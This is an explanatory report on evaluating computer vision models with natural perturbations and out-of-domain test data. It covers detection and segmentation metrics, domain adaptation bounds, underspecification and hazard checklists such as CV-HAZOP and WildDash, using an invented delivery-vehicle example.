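# Testing Vision Systems with Natural Perturbations and Out-of-Domain Data

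## What a vision test measures

A computer vision system takes in an image and describes what it contains, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, where a pedestrian is, or which parts of a street are road and which are pavement. Most such systems today are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that developers tune on images with known answers. To test one, an evaluator runs it on other images that people have labelled with the right answers and counts how often its output matches the labels. The result depends heavily on which images the evaluator picks. A system with an excellent score on sunny photographs may do badly in fog, behind a muddy lens, or in a town whose streets look unlike those in its training images. Evaluators use natural perturbations and out-of-domain data to look for such failures before anyone relies on the system.

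A small, imaginary delivery vehicle will serve as an example. It drives itself through town at low speed and must detect pedestrians with its camera. Its makers trained the detector mostly on images taken on clear days in three cities. All numbers given for the vehicle in this report are invented.

### Labels, boxes and pixels

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi et al., 2024) sorts vision tasks by whether a model classifies whole images, objects or individual pixels.

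An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label for the whole image and outputs the most probable one. The usual score is accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly, but accuracy is badly misleading when the thing that matters is rare. If 2% of the vehicle's images contain a pedestrian, a classifier that always outputs "no pedestrian" is 98% accurate. Its miss rate, the share of images with a pedestrian that it labels "no pedestrian", is 100%.

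An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("person", "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Scoring the detector requires a rule for when a predicted box is close enough to the labelled one. The usual rule is based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's labelled box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The standard requirement in *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the paper behind one of the field's main image collections, is an IoU of at least 0.5, so this prediction is close enough.

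Every box is then either a true positive (TP), which matches a pedestrian, or a false positive (FP), which matches nothing. A pedestrian without a matching box is a false negative (FN). From these counts come:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

Suppose the vehicle's test set has 2,000 images with 1,000 pedestrians in them, and the detector draws 1,000 boxes, of which 900 are right. Precision is 90%, the miss rate is 10%, and there is one false alarm for every 20 images. These figures hold for one confidence threshold, below which the software discards boxes. At a lower threshold the detector might find 950 pedestrians but also draw 400 false boxes, which halves the misses and quadruples the false alarms.

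Average precision covers all the confidence thresholds. The evaluator sorts the boxes from most to least confident, notes precision and recall after each one, and takes the area under the resulting curve. With two pedestrians and three boxes that are right, wrong, and right in that order, precision is 1 when recall reaches ½ and ⅔ when recall reaches 1, so the average precision is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over the classes. In the notation of *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), mAP@50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, while mAP@50:95 averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher.

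But a vehicle runs at one threshold, and mAP does not give the miss rate there. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set the threshold of a widely used, unmodified detector so that it would miss at most 20% of objects in clear-day images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving video. At the same threshold, the detector missed 28–36% of objects at night. Bringing the miss rate back under 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, which would make a vehicle that brakes for each one unusable.

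To fix this, they have the user choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being a real object, the expected loss is λp for dropping it and 1 − p for keeping it, so the software should keep it whenever p is at least 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, that means keeping every box with at least a 10% chance of being real. Pedestrian detection researchers have long used a score that reflects this trade-off more closely than mAP does. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) reports that the standard evaluation on the Caltech pedestrian dataset averages the miss rate over settings that produce between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image.

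Averaging over classes loses information too. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness after training them only on clear daytime scenes. For one of them, YOLO11m, mAP50 over four classes was 0.682 in clear weather and 0.688 in fog, but the score for persons fell from 0.639 to 0.573. Higher scores for buses and trucks offset this drop, and the fog images contained only 23 buses. At night, the detector's precision on persons barely changed (0.75 to 0.74), but its recall fell from 0.55 to 0.36, meaning it missed 64% of the people instead of 45%.

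A segmentation model gives every pixel a class, and its usual score is again IoU, now calculated by counting pixels: TP / (TP + FP + FN) for each class, over the whole test set. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) introduced a collection of street scenes from 50 mostly German cities in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, and they point out that this measure favours large objects. Suppose one pedestrian close to the vehicle covers 20,000 pixels and four distant ones cover 500 each. A model that labels the near one perfectly and misses the other four has an IoU of 20,000/22,000, or 0.91. Cordts and colleagues therefore added a second score that weights each pixel by the average size of an object in its class divided by the size of the object it belongs to. On the same five pedestrians, that score is 0.20.

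### From the test set to the road

*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, describes the standard way to divide labelled images into three parts. Developers use the training images to set the model's adjustable numbers, and the validation images, typically 10–20% of the training data, to choose between versions of the model. They hold back the test images until the end, because a model can do well on images it has in effect memorised.

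The owner of the delivery vehicle wants to know the error rate in use, on images nobody has recorded yet. The error rate on the test set estimates this, and part of the gap between the two is due to chance. With 1,000 pedestrians and a miss rate of 10%, chance accounts for about two percentage points either way, and more if many of the pedestrians come from consecutive frames of the same video. Another part of the gap comes from reusing the test set, because developers who see the score, adjust the model and test again begin to fit the model to that set.

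More test images reduce the first problem and fresh images reduce the second, but neither helps if the test set has the wrong mix of conditions. The miss rate in use is the average of the miss rates in each condition, weighted by the share of pedestrians the vehicle meets in that condition. Suppose the vehicle misses 10% of pedestrians on clear days and 40% on wet nights. A test set of only clear-day images gives a miss rate of 10%. In November, a quarter of the pedestrians it meets are out on wet nights and the rest on clear days, so the miss rate in use is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 40% = 17.5%, even though the model hasn't changed. Ten thousand more clear-day images would only have made the 10% estimate more precise. Brown and colleagues make the same point in statistical terms, writing that a larger test set lowers the variance of the estimate and a more diverse one lowers its bias.

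The mix of images in a test set affects the score even in good weather. Cordts and colleagues deliberately recorded no heavy rain or snow, yet a network they trained scored 3.8 percentage points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set. They suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days explained the difference.

### Three questions about one detector

Brown and colleagues distinguish three properties that a single test score tends to combine: performance on new data of the same kind, on perturbed data, and on data from a different distribution. For the delivery vehicle, these are as follows.

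The in-domain test set measures how well the detector works on new images of the familiar kind, such as a crossing in one of the three training cities on another sunny morning, with a different woman pushing a different pram. The detector's miss rate on this set was 10%. The evaluator partly controls how familiar the test images are. Cityscapes assigns each city entirely to the training, validation or test set, so its test images show streets the model has never seen. A random split would have put pictures of the same street in both the training and test sets, making the test easier.

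An evaluator can also blur or darken the same photograph of the woman with the pram, or add haze, to test whether the detector still finds her when only the image quality has changed. Because every altered image has an unaltered original, the evaluator can compare individual cases as well as totals. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for image classifiers, the drop in accuracy equals the share of images that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. The same arithmetic applies to pedestrian detection. If the miss rate on 1,000 pedestrians rises from 10% to 18%, the detector may now miss 80 pedestrians it found before, or it may miss 130 it found before and find 50 it previously missed. The detector is considerably less stable in the second case.

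Repeating the test at increasing strengths gives a robustness curve, which plots performance against the severity of the perturbation. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, the guide to an open-source toolkit that simulates camera effects, describes cliffs in these curves as particularly worrying because a small change in conditions causes a large loss of performance. For the vehicle, a gradual decline as visibility falls to 50 metres would be easier to manage than a sudden collapse at 120 metres.

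The whole mix of images can also change, as when the company sends the vehicle to a harbour town in November. Each picture may be sharp, but the people in it wear hoods and carry umbrellas, the ground is wet cobble, and it gets dark before the afternoon round is over. The shift towards wet nights alone raises the miss rate to 17.5%. If the unfamiliar streets also raise the clear-day rate from 10% to 14%, the overall rate becomes 20.5%. No harbour image has a matching image from the training cities, so the evaluator can compare only overall rates. The horizontal axis of a robustness curve also has no obvious scale here. Brown and colleagues suggest statistical measures of the distance between two datasets, or measures that experts design for the purpose, but both are harder to interpret than metres of visibility. Evaluators can keep some data of this sort out of training and reserve it for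 testing. The operational design domain (the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work) gives them a first list of places and conditions to look for.

### Natural and adversarial perturbations

A natural perturbation comes from weather, light, dirt or the camera itself, and is not aimed at any model. To create an adversarial perturbation, an attacker or researcher uses an optimisation procedure to find the small change to a particular image that does the most damage to a particular model's performance. The changed image can look untouched to a person. Tests with natural perturbations mostly estimate a system's average performance under a given condition, while adversarial tests look for the worst case within a permitted amount of change. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both, even where an attack is unlikely, because the worst case may expose a weakness that random changes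 miss.

Neither test can replace the other. A detector might withstand every change of up to two brightness levels per pixel and still miss a pedestrian in fog, which changes most pixels by much more. A thousand foggy images, in turn, may not include the pattern an attacker would choose.

The word "natural" also has another use, which causes confusion. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses "natural" only for shifts between sets of unmodified images, and "synthetic" for shifts made by altering existing images to test robustness. Fog added by software is synthetic by that definition, but it is still a natural perturbation in this report's sense because it imitates weather rather than an attack.

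### Why fog counts twice

Fog falls under two of the three questions because it can be treated as a perturbation or as a new domain. Foggy Cityscapes, which Taylor and colleagues describe in their survey of earlier work, consists of clear Cityscapes images to which researchers added fog using a physical model. Each foggy image has a clear original, as a perturbation test requires. Other researchers treat the same collection as a new domain and try to adapt a detector trained on clear images to it. Fog alters individual images, and a month of it also changes the overall mix of images. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness assessment under the EU's AI Act, notes more generally that natural perturbations move the test data away from the distribution on which the model was trained.

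Recorded fog brings other changes with it. Drivers switch on their headlights, the road is often damp, and fewer people may be out walking. In the study by Mahin and colleagues, the score for persons was 9–13% lower in fog than in clear weather, depending on the detector. They attribute such losses solely to the environment, but their clear images came from BDD100K and their foggy ones from ACDC, a separate collection of driving scenes in bad conditions. The camera and the streets therefore changed along with the weather, and the study cannot separate their effects. Rendered fog would have isolated the effect of haze, but the result would then have depended on the accuracy of the rendering formula. A score for "performance in fog" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the fog was rendered or recorded and, if recorded, where and with what camera the clear comparison images were taken.

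## Theory: why to hold back data unlike the training data

Images unlike the training data, such as foggy pictures from a new town, are expensive to collect and label, and developers who have some will usually want to train on them. The case for holding some back starts with the ordinary test set. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The split provides a mathematical guarantee only under certain conditions.

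### What a random split guarantees

Suppose an evaluator draws n test images independently and at random from the same source as the images the system will meet in use, and the developers freeze the model before anyone sees its score. Each image is then like the toss of a biased coin, with an unknown probability e that the model gets it wrong. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the measured error rate ê is likely to stray from e:

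P(|ê − e| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). For 10,000 images t is 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. Halving that margin takes four times as many images. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so the margin is the same for a network with a hundred million parameters as for a one-line rule. This reasoning doesn't apply to training images, because the developers fitted the model to them. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023), which builds on bounds of this type, explains why training data alone cannot show how well a model generalises.

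The guarantee covers only the source of the test images. If the delivery vehicle misses 10% of 10,000 independent pedestrians recorded on clear days, its true clear-day miss rate is very probably between 8.6% and 11.4%, but it still misses 17.5% with November's share of wet nights. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) write in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that a test on same-distribution data guarantees nothing about behaviour in deployment. A random split will expose a model that has memorised its training pictures, but not one that has learned patterns peculiar to three cities, because the test pictures come from those cities too.

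### A bound for new domains, and why it rarely helps

Theorists have tried to extend the guarantee to domains for which nobody has labels. The best-known attempt is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two possible outputs, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Call the training domain the source and the new one the target, and let H be a class of classifiers, for instance all networks with a given architecture. Then for every classifier h in H:

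target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

An ordinary in-domain test measures the source error. The divergence d measures how differently classifiers behave in the two domains, based on how often pairs of them disagree. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between a pair's disagreement rate on source images and its rate on target images. Estimating d requires images from both domains but no labels.

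The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can reach. It is large when no classifier in H works well in both places. Suppose the people who labelled the harbour town images counted cyclists as pedestrians, but those who labelled the training images did not. Any classifier will then be wrong about lone cyclists in one place or the other, however alike the pictures look. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that even a divergence of zero may therefore not be enough.

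Invented numbers can illustrate the proof. Suppose h is wrong on 10% of source images, and the best joint classifier is wrong on 3% of source images and 5% of target images, so λ is 8%. Wherever the two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 10 + 3 = 13% of source images. If ½d is 26 points, they disagree on at most 13 + 26 = 39% of target images. The best joint classifier is wrong on 5% of target images, so h is wrong on at most 39 + 5 = 44%.

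For a deep network, the bound is usually much worse than that, or impossible to calculate. Finding λ takes labels from the target domain, and an evaluator who had those could measure the target error directly. Finding d means searching over all pairs of networks, and an incomplete search gives too low a value. A flexible class of networks may also contain one that tells harbour photographs from city photographs perfectly, in which case ½d is 100% and the bound rules out no target error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says that the bound gets looser as the domains become easier to tell apart.

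The full theorem also includes an allowance for error in estimating d from a finite number of images. The allowance grows with the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of images that the class can label in every possible way. For large networks, the VC dimension exceeds the number of parameters. With a VC dimension of one million, the allowance alone stays above 100% until the evaluator has about 670 million images from each domain.

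Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25 published bounds of this general kind. None of the original papers includes a computed value for its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson calculated four bounds for small image tasks using handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They made the tasks easy by ensuring that the source contained every sort of image found in the target and that the right label for a given image never changed. All four bounds still came out above 100%. Some fell to informative values when the researchers used part of the training data to choose the starting point of the analysis, but those values apply to a random family of networks, not to the single network a company would install. A new town is also a harder case than these tasks, because it will contain scenes that the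 training cities did not.

Rosenfeld and Garg proposed a better bound in 2023 that replaces the search over all pairs with a single "critic", a second network trained to agree with the model on source images and disagree with it as much as possible on target images. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) notes that the bound's accuracy depends heavily on how well the critic achieves this. The bound also assumes that the critic diverges from the model at least as much as the true labels do, an assumption that *ODD* (2025) discusses. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (November 2026) removed an unwanted error term from another line of guarantees. None of these improvements gives a miss rate for the harbour town without an assumption about the town.

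### What unlabelled images cannot settle

Unlabelled images from the harbour town may not be enough even to estimate the classifier's error there, let alone guarantee it. Suppose half the images from the training cities contain a pedestrian. The classifier flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest, so it flags 45% of all images and is wrong on 15%. In the harbour town it flags 66%. If this is because 80% of the images there contain a pedestrian, the error rate is 18%. But if pedestrians still appear in half the images and the classifier is mistaking mooring bollards for people, it correctly flags 40% of all images, wrongly flags 26% and misses another 10%, for an error rate of 36%. Someone has to look at the images to find out which explanation is right, which amounts to labelling them.

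Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Nobody can determine a classifier's target accuracy, even with complete knowledge of the labelled source data and the unlabelled target images, unless assumptions about the shift also determine the right labels. Their method for estimating target accuracy still worked well on many datasets. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source images above it equals the model's accuracy on the source data, then uses the share of target images above that threshold as the estimate. These estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But their proof implies that the method must fail for some kinds of shift, and an evaluator can't tell from the unlabelled images alone which kind is present.

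### Models that tie on the ordinary test

If almost every pedestrian in the three training cities stands on pale paving, one detector could learn to look for legs and another for upright shapes on pale paving. Both could miss 10% of pedestrians on the in-domain test, and they might well still have the same miss rate after another million images from the same cities. Only the detector that looks for legs would still work on the harbour's dark cobbles.

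D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They distinguish this from cases where using a bad cue improves performance on the training data, such as a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model trained to do well on those pictures would learn to use the ink. With an underspecified procedure, the model returned can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number the software uses to generate a network's starting values.

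To show this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary test images, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Thirty copies of a larger and better model averaged 86.2% on ordinary images, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on images with severely altered contrast. Small differences in accuracy between copies on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the altered ones.

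The effect was weaker in some tests. For ResNet-50, the spread under brightening was only 0.3 points. On ObjectNet, a set of new photographs showing familiar objects in varied settings, it was 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 points for the larger model. The largest spreads therefore came from corruptions made by software. But D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, and the copies differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera, though a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference.

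The phenomenon persists in models newer than these. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), a study outside computer vision, varied the models' starting weights and the order of their training data. Neither affected in-domain accuracy, but out-of-domain accuracy often changed by 10% or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90%. In-domain and out-of-domain accuracy often rise together among models of widely differing quality, but an evaluator needs data from outside the training domain to choose between models with the same in-domain accuracy.

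### Lohn's argument for testing

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, reaches the same conclusion from the practice of certifying aircraft, cars and power plants. Evaluators almost always draw the hold-out set at random from the same collection as the training data, but a system in use will meet situations unlike either. Software that recognises unfamiliar inputs is useful if the system can then stop or hand over to a person, but a car without a steering wheel cannot hand over to a sleeping passenger and has to steer using whatever image it has. For such systems, Lohn writes, there is "no choice but to estimate the OOD [out-of-distribution] performance".

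Lohn also ran a small experiment that tested five networks on a thousand ImageNet photographs, degraded in ten ways at ten strengths each. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, which Lohn took to suggest that neural networks are less brittle than their reputation. However, the accuracy curves had different shapes. Two networks were comparatively robust to changes in brightness, and two others to noise. All five lost more accuracy when many small patches were scattered over the image than when one large patch hid the same area. An evaluator who tested only the large patch would have overestimated how well the networks would handle something like falling snow.

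The proof by Garg and colleagues partly supports Lohn. Inference from unlabelled data can work, but checking that it did requires labelled data from the new domain. Lohn proposes sorting unfamiliar conditions into rough levels, from near the training data to very far from it, then estimating how often each level will occur and setting a required performance for it.

### Five cities are five observations

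Suppose the company follows this advice and reserves five cities, with 2,000 labelled pedestrians in each. The detector misses 5%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 23% of them, an average of 10%. With 10,000 pedestrians in total, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points, which is fair for the average over these five cities. But the company wants to estimate the miss rate in cities it has not visited yet, and for that it has only five observations, one per city.

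The five miss rates have a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so their average has a standard error of 7.4/√5 = 3.3 points. With so few observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a margin of 9.2 points and an interval from about 1% to 19%. Recording ten times as many pedestrians in each city would hardly change the interval, because its width comes from the differences between cities. Twenty cities with the same average and spread would narrow it to roughly 6.5–13.5%.

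All this assumes that the five cities can be treated as a random sample of future cities. Companies tend to pick cities for convenience, and results from five inland cities are weak evidence for how a system will perform in a harbour. The method also assumes that miss rates roughly follow a bell curve, and the one value of 23% is some reason to doubt that. Hoeffding's bound doesn't need the second assumption, but with only five cities it gives a margin of 61 percentage points.

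In analysing training, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, also assume that the training domains and future domains are random draws from a larger population. In their bound on the average error in unseen domains, part of the uncertainty shrinks as the number of images grows, but another part shrinks only as the number of domains grows. A company with a fixed budget should therefore usually prefer images of a few hundred pedestrians from each of many cities to images of many thousands from each of a few cities.

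The average may not be what matters most, either. Rostamzadeh and colleagues object that averages hide rare but severe failures, such as the one in the fifth city. Li and colleagues give a formula that uses the mean and standard deviation across domains to limit how bad results can be in most of them. If the true mean and standard deviation across cities were 10% and 7.4 points, at least nine cities in ten would have a miss rate below about 32%, whatever the shape of the distribution. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) instead counts the domains in which the model reaches a required standard. If the standard is a miss rate below 10%, four of the five cities pass. With so few cities, the 95% interval for the share of all cities that would pass runs from 28% to over 99%.

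### Objections to reserving data

Developers can fairly object that the five cities would be more useful as training data. A detector trained on images of dark cobbles might not fail on them, and measuring a worse detector's error more accurately does not protect anybody. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to train on everything when data are expensive, but warn that the reported error then looks artificially low and that operators lose trust in the system when they discover its real limits.

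A common compromise is to rotate the held-out domain, as *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) describes. The developers train on four cities and test on the fifth, repeat this so that each city is held out once, and average the five results. Every city then contributes to both training and testing, but this requires five training runs. Li and colleagues show that holding out whole domains gives an unbiased estimate of the average error in unseen domains, whereas holding out random images from known domains underestimates that error.

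Performance on one reserved domain is also weak evidence of performance on the next. If the company had reserved only one of its five cities, it might have reported 5% or 23%. *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2022) argues that results on the field's few benchmark datasets are a poor indicator for other unseen domains. It proposes instead calculating a model's worst-case loss at a given distance from the training data. This removes the dependence on a few chosen datasets, but the company would still have to know how far the next city's data is from its training data.

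Testing on a single domain can more easily refute a general claim than confirm it. If the company says that its vehicle misses no more than 10% of pedestrians in any city, one city with a well-measured miss rate of 23% proves it wrong. The chance of finding such a city depends on how many cities the company reserves for testing. If a fifth of all cities are that bad, a random choice of one city will find a bad one 20% of the time, a choice of five 67% of the time, and a choice of ten 89% of the time. Choosing cities that look difficult should improve these odds, but their average miss rate would then no longer estimate the average over all cities.

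The most serious problem arises when developers use the reserved set to choose between models. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney and colleagues, 2020) examined VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images. Its designers made the common answers in the test set differ from those in training, so that models could not succeed by repeating the usual answer. But the benchmark had no official validation set, and many researchers tuned their methods on the test set. Their methods came to exploit the fact that answers common in training were rare in the test. To show how little the scores meant, Teney and colleagues drew answers at random, without looking at the image, and beat the best published results on some types of question.

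Reuse does not always do this much damage. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reviews evidence that on ordinary benchmarks, models that did better on a much-used test set also did better on a fresh one. Hoeffding's bound suggests why moderate reuse can be harmless there. If developers fix 100 models in advance and test them all on the same 10,000 images, the margin of error that covers every model at once is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single model. Reuse is riskier with data from outside the training domain. Teney and colleagues point out that the best settings for such data are likely to differ greatly from the best settings for the training data, so tuning on the out-of-domain data can raise scores more. Overfitting is also easier when there are few observations, and a company that reserves five cities for testing has only five.

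The remedy is to use some domains for choosing models and keep others for the final test. Limiting what developers learn from each test also helps. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes an algorithm that does this by answering queries about the test set while revealing little about individual examples.

Rotation has the same problem if the developers use its scores to choose their settings, because the best score will then be slightly too high. It also leaves the shipped model untested in new cities, since developers usually train a final model on all five cities after the rotation and install that one in the vehicle. This model was trained on more cities than any of the five they tested, so it will probably do at least as well in a sixth. But if the training procedure is underspecified, one more run may produce a model that behaves differently there. To measure the detector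 it ships, the company has to keep at least one city out of the final training run as well.

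## Expert analysis: which natural conditions to test

A company that holds data back for testing has to choose which conditions the data should cover. If it waits for the vehicle to fail before adding the conditions that caused the failure, someone may get hurt. Chemical engineers have the same problem with new plants, and vision researchers have borrowed one of their methods for working out in advance what could go wrong.

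### From the operating conditions to the camera

The search starts with the operational design domain. Suppose the delivery vehicle is designed to operate on paved town streets, at up to 15 km/h, between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m., in any weather with visibility of at least 50 metres. Rain and snow then belong in the test set, and so does darkness, because some of those hours are dark in December. Fog that reduces visibility to just under 50 metres belongs there too, because the vehicle has to recognise when it must stop.

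A definition like this describes streets and weather but may leave out the state of the camera. To find the missing conditions, testers can trace the light from its source to the stored image and ask at each step how information about a pedestrian could be lost.

A low sun can overexpose half the image, and a flickering street lamp can change the brightness from one frame to the next. Fog scatters light and lowers contrast, while a snowflake close to the lens may cover more of the image than a distant child does. A pedestrian may wear a dark coat against a dark wall, or appear a second time as a reflection in a shop window. Parked vans, hedges and umbrellas can hide people completely.

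Mud, raindrops, condensation and scratches on the lens cover block or bend the light. The lens may drift out of focus, and a knock can leave the camera pointing slightly to one side. The sensor adds noise in dim light and blurs anything that moves during a long exposure. The camera's software may get the colours wrong, and heavy compression can smear a distant figure into the background.

### Guide words for a camera

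A walk like this depends on what the testers happen to think of. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which originated in the chemical industry in the early 1970s, makes it more systematic. A team divides the plant into parts, lists the parameters of each part, and combines every parameter with a fixed set of guide words. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve (the part), its flow (the parameter) and "too much" (the guide words). The team then works out what each combination could mean and what harm might follow.

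In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied the method to computer vision. They treated the scene, the camera and the algorithm as a single flow of information and defined a hazard as anything that causes a loss of information. They recorded each hazard at the place where the loss first occurs. Their model has seven such places: light sources, the medium (usually air), single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Together these have 52 parameters. Of the 17 guide words, seven are standard, such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of", and the other ten, such as "close" and "faster", concern space and time.

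That gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. The experts found no meaning for some and several for others, so the final list had 947 entries. The work took nine vision experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger in the magazine *ERCIM News*.

One parameter of the optics is transparency. The published *CV-HAZOP Checklist* includes these entries for it:

| Guide word | Possible meaning | Possible result |
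|---|---|---|
| No | No light gets through the optics | The algorithm takes a blocked lens for complete darkness |
| Less | The optics let through less light than expected | The image is underexposed |
| Part of | Dirt covers part of the lens | Blurred areas or a false pattern lead to wrong detections |
| Spatial aperiodic | Transparency varies irregularly across the lens | Two cameras are hard to use together, because the dirt on each differs |

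The "part of" entry is still too general to test, so a tester might give the delivery vehicle a specific case in which dried mud covers the lower left third of the lens cover and hides a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The vehicle passes if it detects her, or if it reports a blocked view and stops. For the "no" entry, a tester covers the lens completely in daylight and checks that the vehicle doesn't drive on as if the street were dark and empty.

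To find out whether the entries describe real difficulties, Zendel and colleagues applied them to stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching the images of two cameras. Six experts classified 289 of the 947 entries as relevant to this task, 552 as irrelevant and 106 as impossible to judge from the images. They then looked for the relevant hazards in three well-known test sets. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained the most, with 76 (26%). All three sets lacked many effects of the air, the sensor and several light sources acting together.

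The experts also outlined the image areas where they saw a hazard. For all six algorithms and all three test sets, the error rate was 5% to 123% higher in the outlined areas than in the whole image. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas did not explain the difference. The KITTI results were erratic because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances had failed on many of the surfaces that were also hard for the cameras. The experiment shows that people who use the list can point to difficult areas, but it can't show how much the list helped them because it had no comparison group of experts working without it.

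### From the checklist to WildDash

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018), in *WildDash*, used the checklist to build a new benchmark for segmenting road scenes. They removed most of the entries about timing, since their task used single images, and rewrote the rest for driving. They wanted to score each hazard separately, but some appeared in too few images, and others were impossible to tell apart. Blur, for instance, may come from motion or poor focus. So they merged the hazards into ten groups by their effect on the image: blur, road coverage, lens distortion, a visible bonnet, occlusion, overexposure, underexposure, particles such as fog and snow, marks or reflections on the windscreen, and unusual versions of familiar objects.

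The images came from dashcam videos on YouTube. For every frame, the researchers rated the severity of each of the ten hazards as none, low or high. *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems* (Murschitz, 2018) reports more than 15 frames for each hazard and severity level. The benchmark also included 15 negative tests, among them an aquarium and an upside-down street, to check whether a system would mark its output as invalid when it could not interpret the image.

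The best of three baseline networks had a mean IoU of 32.2% on frames without overexposure and 17.0% on frames with severe overexposure. For underexposure, the score fell from 31.5% to 20.8%. Particles made little difference, with 30.2% on clear frames and 29.3% on the worst ones, but this group combined fog and heavy rain with light snowfall, and the researchers planned to split it. The score also fell from 32.9% to 22.4% on frames where the bonnet was visible. It is hard to see why a bonnet would make the rest of the street so much harder to interpret, so these frames probably differed in other ways too, such as the camera or the country. Such comparisons can still suggest which hazards to test more closely.

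These networks date from 2018. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, reports that WildDash 2 has more than twenty times as many cases as the original benchmark. The team also trained prototype classifiers to recognise hazards in raw video, which would save people from searching hours of uneventful driving footage for brief hazards such as glare.

### A table and a grid

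A company can also begin with a shorter list. *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, from the documentation of the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), gives the impact and root cause of 20 problems and the settings they affect, such as ground cameras, ships, drones or satellites. For example, water droplets on the lens obscure parts of the image or put them out of focus, and create bright spots that may confuse the algorithm. The table lists the sensor as the root cause and ground and sea as the affected settings. It also covers problems that following the light path might miss, such as wrong metadata and unstable frame rates.

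Where the toolkit can simulate a problem, the entry lists the function that does so. The toolkit has no function for strong shadows, glare or dirt on the lens, so a team that tested only what the software can render would miss all three. A separate matrix rates the severity of nine risks as low or high. It rates extreme illumination low and fog high, but in WildDash, exposure problems harmed performance far more than particles did. This doesn't prove the matrix wrong, because the WildDash particle group was a poor measure of fog. Still, a company should treat such ratings as a starting point and check them on its own detector.

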